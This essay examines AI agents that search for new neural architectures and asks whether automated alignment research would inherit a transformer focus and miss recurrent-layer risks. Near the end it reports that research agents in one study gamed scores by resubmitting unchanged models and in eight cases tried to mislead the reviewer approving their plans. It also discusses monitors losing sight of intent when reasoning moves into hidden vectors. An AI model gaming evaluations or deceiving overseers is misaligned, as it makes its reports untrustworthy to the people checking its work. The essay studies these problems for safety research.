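*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, the best-known attempt to automate architecture research. One AI agent proposes a change to a linear-attention layer and writes the code, another trains the model and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The system started from DeltaNet, the recurrent design with overwriting but no forgetting.

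The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which is small by the standards of AI companies.

The best of the five scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet on average over 14 tests, while Mamba-2 scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet. The paper first appeared as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, with an abstract that presented the system as artificial superintelligence for AI research. Readers online found this boastful, and one suspected that the winning designs had merely benefited from random variation.

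The paper's results give that suspicion some support. The best design gained 1.52 points on the eight tests that had guided the search but only 0.25 on six new ones. Gated DeltaNet, which clearly beat Mamba-2 in the Olmo team's experiments, came last here, 0.58 points below plain DeltaNet. Most of that gap comes from one test of yes-or-no questions. If one test can change the ranking of well-studied designs, a lead of less than one point is weak evidence that a design is better.

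The five finalist designs also processed tokens 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42–99% more memory. Since all the models trained on the same number of tokens, some of the gain may come from extra computation. But the system also turned its findings into general rules about gating and routing, and applying these to three other recurrent designs improved all of them, by 0.14 to 2.05 points, which suggests that the search found more than noise.

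### The 2026 successors

A newer search compared designs more fairly. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set up a team of 16 AI researchers, all running on GPT-6 Astra, each with a background in a different field. Every design got the same total amount of computation, so designs that needed more computation per token trained on fewer tokens.

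The team's best design, Context-First DeltaNet, starts from Gated DeltaNet-2, which has separate controls for erasing and writing. It adds a vector c_t to the usual matrix memory, so that in simplified form the output is

S_t q_t + c_t

The vector contributes the same content for every query. When the vector and the matrix together predict a stored value wrongly, the layer corrects the vector first, and the matrix then learns only the remaining error. One agent proposed the vector, and others changed how the layer updates it. An agent with a background in predictive representations settled on correcting the vector first after the opposite order had made retrieval worse.

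The table shows the results at 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The other columns are accuracies in percent.

| Design | Perplexity (WikiText) | Common sense | Synthetic retrieval | Real-world retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.27 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 33.2 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 16.05 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 32.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 16.05 | 52.7 | 66.9 | 32.5 |
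| Context-First DeltaNet | 15.74 | 54.5 | 67.3 | 33.4 |

The new design leads narrowly in every column. Its advantage over Gated DeltaNet-2 in synthetic retrieval fell from 4 points at 150 million parameters, the size used in the search, to 0.4 at 1.3 billion. It might disappear in a large model.

People had told the agents in both searches to work on linear attention, and neither search included a transformer in its main comparison. The results show that agents can improve a recurrent layer, but not that they would pick one.

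Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*. They had 11 agents combine basic building blocks into whole models and compared the results with Llama 3.2, a transformer, at 1 billion parameters. The search produced both improved transformers and hybrids with Mamba layers. One of the transformers improved accuracy by 2.4% and the corresponding hybrid by 3.8%, so a developer who followed these results would move towards hybrids.

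That move may not require agents, however. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) used a conventional automated search and also found hybrids that beat Llama 3.2, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters. When Pepe and colleagues asked agents to write new attention mechanisms rather than combine known parts, the agents' mechanisms came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs on two long-text tasks but didn't beat them.

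AI-run research might also focus on areas other than architecture. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) applied a successor of ASI-Arch to training data and learning algorithms as well as architectures. Better data selection raised average scores by 3.96 points, about four times the best architectural gain, although the baselines and tests differed. Better data helps transformers as much as it helps other architectures, so an AI company that automates research to get the largest quick gains could leave the architecture unchanged.

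### How varied are the agents' ideas?

Moving away from the transformer would probably require unfamiliar designs, and AI agents propose few of these. Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the origin of each component in ASI-Arch's designs. It attributed 51.7% of components to published human research, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% of components were classified as original. These designs mostly relied on gates and convolutions, both standard parts of recurrent layers.

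The same pattern appears outside architecture research. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents worked on five AI research problems, including how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs on that problem, the methods had different names, but all of them combined small add-on weight matrices with a penalty for changing important weights.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a blind comparison in which reviewers rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. But it warns that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the published literature and still follow a few templates. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) suggests that this clustering may be a property of current models, so adding more agents may not help.

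The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some reason for hope. When they repeated their search without the different scientific backgrounds, it stopped improving after iteration 22 of 80, and its best design scored 0.54 on the researchers' combined measure. With the backgrounds, the best design came at iteration 68 and scored 1.04. Each result came from a single run, so luck may explain part of the difference. The search with varied backgrounds still produced a refinement of Gated DeltaNet-2, because the rules allowed it to change only the recurrent layer.

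Nobody seems to have given human researchers and agents the same architecture problem and compared how varied their proposals were, so none of this shows that agents explore a narrower range of ideas than people do.

### Rules that filter out unusual designs

These systems' scoring also favours small changes. ASI-Arch stops any training run more than twice as slow as the baseline, and Liu and colleagues reject designs that take at least 1.2 times as long per step. Such limits save money, but they also rule out new ideas whose first implementation is slow. An agent that had thought of Mamba's state update, but not the parallel scan that makes it fast, would probably have had to drop the idea.

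Agents that are better at writing kernels could ease this problem by optimising a design before the speed test. Liu and colleagues already let a coding agent repair an implementation that fails, but the limit stays fixed.

ASI-Arch also discards any design whose training loss (its prediction error) falls more than 10% below the baseline. This rule is sensible because such a drop usually comes from a bug that lets the model see the tokens it should predict. But it would also discard a real improvement of that size unless a person checked the rejected designs.

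The design a search finds also depends on the tests it uses. When Liu and colleagues scored candidates only on predicting text, the search found a different design, which was better on one prediction test but worse at retrieval and common-sense questions. None of the searches scored candidates on how easy they were to interpret or monitor, so these systems would keep a design that improved the scores even if it made the model harder to understand.

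### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a much larger change. In the scenario, thousands of automated researchers at a fictional company help develop "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027. The company's model then reasons in hidden vectors instead of text.

AI 2027 guessed that real companies hadn't fed hidden vectors back into their models because the gain was small compared with the lost training efficiency. A model that uses these vectors has to train on one token at a time, as an LSTM does, and faster kernels wouldn't change that. AI 2027 expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027, because techniques would improve and post-training would make up a larger share of training.

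They wrote that models might instead learn an artificial language that people can't easily read, or that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English. In the second case, they wrote, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be more optimistic.

Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. In July 2025 they added a note pushing their median forecast for a superhuman coder back by 1.5 years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, from February 2026, they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

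By April, the AI Futures Project had become less cautious. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. On 10 November 2026, the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

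An earlier date for automated research means the architectural forecast can be tested sooner, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right. The closest real development is the reported looping in GPT-6 Astra, a much smaller step than the one in the scenario.

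## Would automated alignment research inherit the focus on transformers, and what would it miss?

Automated alignment research would probably inherit part of the focus on transformers, mainly through the problems people give AI agents and the tools the agents use. So far, agents have mostly worked on training models to behave better, which depends little on architecture, and one large study has already done this on a hybrid model. The risk is greater in interpretability, where a tool built for attention can produce plausible but wrong results on a recurrent layer. Agents could also adapt many of these tools to new kinds of layers, because that task often has a clear test of success.

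### What AI agents do now

In automated alignment research, AI systems propose, run or judge the experiments. The strongest results so far come from problems where success can be measured with a number. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A method scores 1 if it does as well as training on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

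In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and wrote the code. Another model checked the code for cheating, and each method then got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

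A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method can't score well if it neglects one benchmark. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 43%, while an ordinary average would give 63%.

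| Failure | Model the agents worked on | Larger model tested later | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen 4B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 9B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen 4B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | Olmo 7B | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo 3 7B | Phi 14B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | Phi 14B | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi 14B | 41% |
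| Hallucination | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 8B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 3 7B | Phi 14B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen 4B | 26% |

In all ten cases, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The harm to the models' other abilities is less clear. Scores for following instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the study's check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

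For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing a total of 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea. But the researchers never saw results and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results show that agents can search through many training methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour, but not that they have better ideas than people.

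### One of the models was a hybrid

Qwen3.5-2B, the model used for three of the ten failures, is a hybrid. Qwen's description of the base model lists 24 layers in six blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, so 18 of the 24 are recurrent. The other four models are transformers. Chen and colleagues chose a model with a lot of room to improve for each failure, and didn't pick Qwen3.5-2B for its architecture.

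The methods that the agents found for this model closed 96%, 79% and 26% of the gap, the best, third-best and worst results in the table. These results show that agents can improve a hybrid's behaviour with ordinary training methods, but not whether hybrids are easier or harder to align, because some failures are harder to fix than others.

The study did not test whether a method found on a transformer also works on a hybrid. It tested four methods on a different model family, such as Phi for a method found on Llama, but both families were transformers each time. It tested the three methods for Qwen3.5-2B on a larger Qwen model, apparently the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B. With the same models, the team could have tried the deception method on Qwen3.5-2B or the reward-hacking method on Gemma, provided that the new model already showed the failure.

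In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best data set had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic hasn't published that model's architecture, but the agent could do the work without it because it was only allowed to write examples. This kind of automated research should carry over most easily to a new architecture.

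### What agents take from the literature

Most published research on the internals of language models studies transformers, and agents learn from that research both in training and when they search for papers. The study by Chen and colleagues shows how strongly earlier papers can influence agents. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one approach from a 2023 paper, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference training. When the team removed the initial literature survey in one sycophancy run, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though a single run is weak evidence.

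Such habits can carry over to a hybrid unnoticed. The paper's representative example is a sycophancy method for Qwen3.5-2B. It uses LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, and attaches them to "the attention and MLP projections" (the MLP is the feed-forward part). In a transformer, that covers both parts of every layer, but only six of Qwen3.5-2B's 24 layers have softmax attention. If "attention" means those six, the method doesn't train the part of the other 18 layers that moves information between tokens. The code would run normally either way, and the method might still work, because it trains the feed-forward part of every layer.

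Some evidence also suggests that agents are no more conventional than people. A language model rated the novelty of the methods. The agents' winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking scored 39 and 42, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea used the same core mechanism.

The agents' habits were also easy to change. On two failures, they switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. When the team accepted only methods that the judge rated as novel, novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and benchmark results were as good or better. In open-ended behavioural tests, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Telling agents to look beyond transformers might work equally well, although asking for novelty in general is different from asking them to study recurrent layers.

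In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with whole research communities. They gave six language models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, and measured how closely the proposals matched what those fields published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities in the papers they cited and the ideas they stated. A proposal can differ from the published work by being too conventional or too unusual, so this result doesn't show that the agents' ideas were narrow.

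### Tools and benchmarks built for transformers

Benchmarks that score what a model writes don't favour any architecture, so the agents could use them on both Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma. However, an agent that studies a hybrid with the interpretability library TransformerLens can record many of the values inside a Gated DeltaNet layer but not its recurrent state. Unless someone asks for more, the agent will probably study what the library provides.

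The agents in Chen and colleagues' study made some use of interpretability. For jailbreaks, they combined safety training with edits to a *refusal direction*, a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Both the model they worked on and the larger one were transformers. The idea of editing a direction would probably transfer to a hybrid, since steering vectors also work on recurrent models.

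Code written for transformers might not work fully on models with recurrent layers. One way to edit a direction in the residual stream is to change every matrix that writes to the stream. A program that finds these matrices by their usual names in transformers would miss the ones in recurrent layers. In a model like Qwen3.5-2B, 18 layers could then still write the direction to the stream, and the program would report no error.

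### Problems that come with a score

Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks. They acknowledge that an agent has no test to improve against if a failure is new or was too rare in earlier models for anyone to have built one. Agents will therefore work mostly on problems where someone has already defined success.

The available scores have a mixed effect on the focus on transformers. Most measure behaviour, so they push agents towards methods that can run on any architecture. But they also push agents away from interpretability, which is where recurrent layers need the most attention, because interpretability lacks widely accepted benchmarks, according to Barez and colleagues. Agents would then neglect recurrent states as a side effect of inheriting a preference for measurable problems.

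Two recent tests suggest that agents are better at solving a given problem than at choosing one. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight fixed AI research problems, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed about 43% as much experimental computing as the best human attempts to reach the same score (uncertainty range 23% to 87%) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

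Political economy is very different from interpretability, so the second result may not apply there. If it does, whoever assigns the problems will largely decide whether agents study recurrent layers. That would make the focus easier to correct, because a company can change an assignment much faster than researchers change their habits, but agents may not notice on their own that recurrent layers are understudied.

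### Judges that copy expert taste

If agents produce thousands of research ideas, people will need other models to help select the best ones. A model that learned to imitate today's experts might also learn their preference for familiar architectures.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was highly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

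Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were among the models that predicted expert taste no better than chance, so these models can't pass much of that taste on.

*TASTE* has limits as a test. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, according to the published schedule. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Differing expectations about how research would turn out, such as whether a technique would generalise, caused 23% of the disagreements. Whether to repeat a transformer study on a recurrent model depends on that kind of expectation, so experts may not share a taste on this question that a model could copy.

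TASTE also says little about architecture. The human proposals it started from came from work on controlling untrusted AI systems, deliberately misaligned test models, and supervising models more capable than people. The listed areas did not include interpretability.

Some evidence suggests how the problem could arise as judges improve. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' choices, the models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A judge that rewards familiar techniques would mark down a proposal about recurrent states for being unusual.

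Training models to score well on a measure like the one in IdeaTaste could have a similar effect. If 95% of next year's interpretability papers were about transformers, a proposal about recurrent states could match at most one paper in 20, however useful it was. This is only a possible use of the measure, since Zhong and colleagues built a test rather than a training method.

### What a focus on transformers would miss

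*AI in 2025*, a review on the forum LessWrong, warns that a shift to one of several alternative architectures could make "large swathes of Transformer-specific safety work irrelevant", but says some methods are surprisingly robust. The experiments on hybrids show more specifically where automated research could go wrong.

Suppose a company asks agents to check whether a hybrid is still following a harmful instruction from early in a conversation. Agents trained on transformer research might look for the instruction in the KV cache and mispredict the model's behaviour, because in most of the hybrids Afendulev and colleagues tested, language and persona depended more on the recurrent state.

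A tool that fails without an error message is more dangerous to an automated programme than one that crashes, because an agent can see a crash and repair the code. For example, many public implementations of hybrid models silently ignore a restored recurrent state if they process the next text all at once. An agent that ran 150 experiments this way would conclude each time that the state has no effect, and a second agent using the same software would confirm the results.

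An agent that patched only the obvious token would also have missed Mamba's one-token shift, again without any error message.

Some human researchers have made the same mistakes. But automation repeats work quickly, so one wrong assumption in shared code can affect hundreds of results before anyone looks at it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three such projects at Arcadia Impact, argues that people need tools to inspect the agents' work and tell whether it is useful.

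In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the general argument that automated research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A case built on a hundred studies would look strong, but if all of them used a tool that can't read the recurrent state, they would all miss any problem that shows up only there.

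A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares this with aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. The commenter credits researchers from outside engineering with identifying the problem as mutual misunderstanding between pilots and automation. Researchers who work mainly on recurrent models could play a similar role here, but only if their funding continues.

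The agents could also become harder to supervise if their architecture changes. Chen and colleagues used a monitor that read the agents' actions and written reasoning, and it found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a lucky score, and one wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer who approved its plans.

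A monitor can find the record of a resubmitted model without reading the agent's reasoning, but it is much harder to establish from code alone that the agent intended to mislead a reviewer. If future research agents do more of their reasoning in loops or hidden vectors, monitors will lose some of the evidence of intent that written reasoning provides, and people who rely on automated research will have less reason to trust it.

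### Why agents may be good at adapting tools

Adapting an interpretability tool to a new architecture is in many ways well suited to agents. The original tool shows what the result should look like, the code for open-weight models is available, and most tools need only a new target or a few new rules. Larson's tool, which uses Claude to draft TransformerLens adapters, is an early example.

A simple test would also catch many mistakes of the kind described above. To check that software restores a hybrid's memory properly, an agent can save both the cache and the recurrent state partway through a text, restore them and continue. The output should match an uninterrupted run, apart from tiny rounding differences, so software that drops the state would fail immediately.

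A similar test exposes the error in the formula that TransformerLens documents for Gated DeltaNet. If the formula assigned the right weight to each earlier token, multiplying each token's value by its weight and adding the results would produce the layer's output, but it doesn't in the earlier example of the rescheduled meeting. An agent could find the mismatch in seconds and keep changing the formula until the sum matched the output.

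*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that automated researchers will do a huge amount of work testing and improving ways to evaluate AI systems, including methods for making them more transparent. The results from Wen, Chen and Sherburn support that prediction for problems with a clear score. If a company wrote good tests for interpretability tools, agents might close the gap between transformers and recurrent models faster than people could.

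But some questions have no known answers to check against. A test can confirm that a tool reads the recurrent state correctly, but not which of the 16,384 numbers in one state matter for safety, or whether a pattern in them amounts to a hidden goal. Researchers can train a model to have a known hidden goal and see whether a tool finds it, as they have done with transformers. Agents could use such models to score their tools, though a goal that arises by accident may look different. Agents would therefore probably adapt existing tools quickly but make slower progress on questions specific to recurrent models.

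### When tools and architectures both change faster

Automation could speed up the development of new architectures as well as the tools for studying them, so faster tool development might not be enough for researchers to keep up. Suppose it takes six months to adapt the tools to a new architecture, and developers replace the architecture after 12 months. Researchers then lack adapted tools for half of its life. If automation makes both processes six times faster, adapting the tools takes one month and the architecture lasts two, so researchers still lack adapted tools half the time.

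In general, if P is the time needed to adapt the tools, L is how long an architecture lasts, and automation speeds up tools by a factor a and architectures by a factor b, the share without adapted tools is

(P/a) / (L/b) = (P/L) × (b/a)

up to a maximum of 100%. Only the ratio of the two speed-ups matters.

| Case | Months to adapt tools | Months an architecture lasts | Share without adapted tools |
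| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Both six times faster | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Tools six times faster, architectures three times | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Tools three times faster, architectures six times | 2 | 2 | 100% |

In the last case, the tools are ready just as the architecture they were meant for goes out of use.

The real numbers are uncertain. Gated DeltaNet appeared in 2024, and TransformerLens first supported several hybrids more than a year later, in April 2026. But few people were in a hurry, because hybrids mattered much less at the start of that period than at the end. Softmax attention has lasted since 2017, which gave researchers years to build tools for it. The example also exaggerates the problem in one respect, because probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders can work on a new model's residual stream from the first day.

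Automation may currently be helping alignment tools keep up with new architectures. Agents can already help adapt the tools, while the architectures that agents have discovered don't appear in any released large model. That could reverse. Chen and colleagues warn that automated alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to obtain. Researchers can score a new layer as soon as a small model finishes training, but before they can score a tool for interpreting that layer, someone has to work out what a correct interpretation would be.

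Developers can also shorten the gap by adapting their tools before release. If a company started three months before it released a model with a new architecture, the uncovered period in the original example would fall from six months to three, or 25% of the architecture's life. Outside researchers can't do this without access to the model or its design before release.
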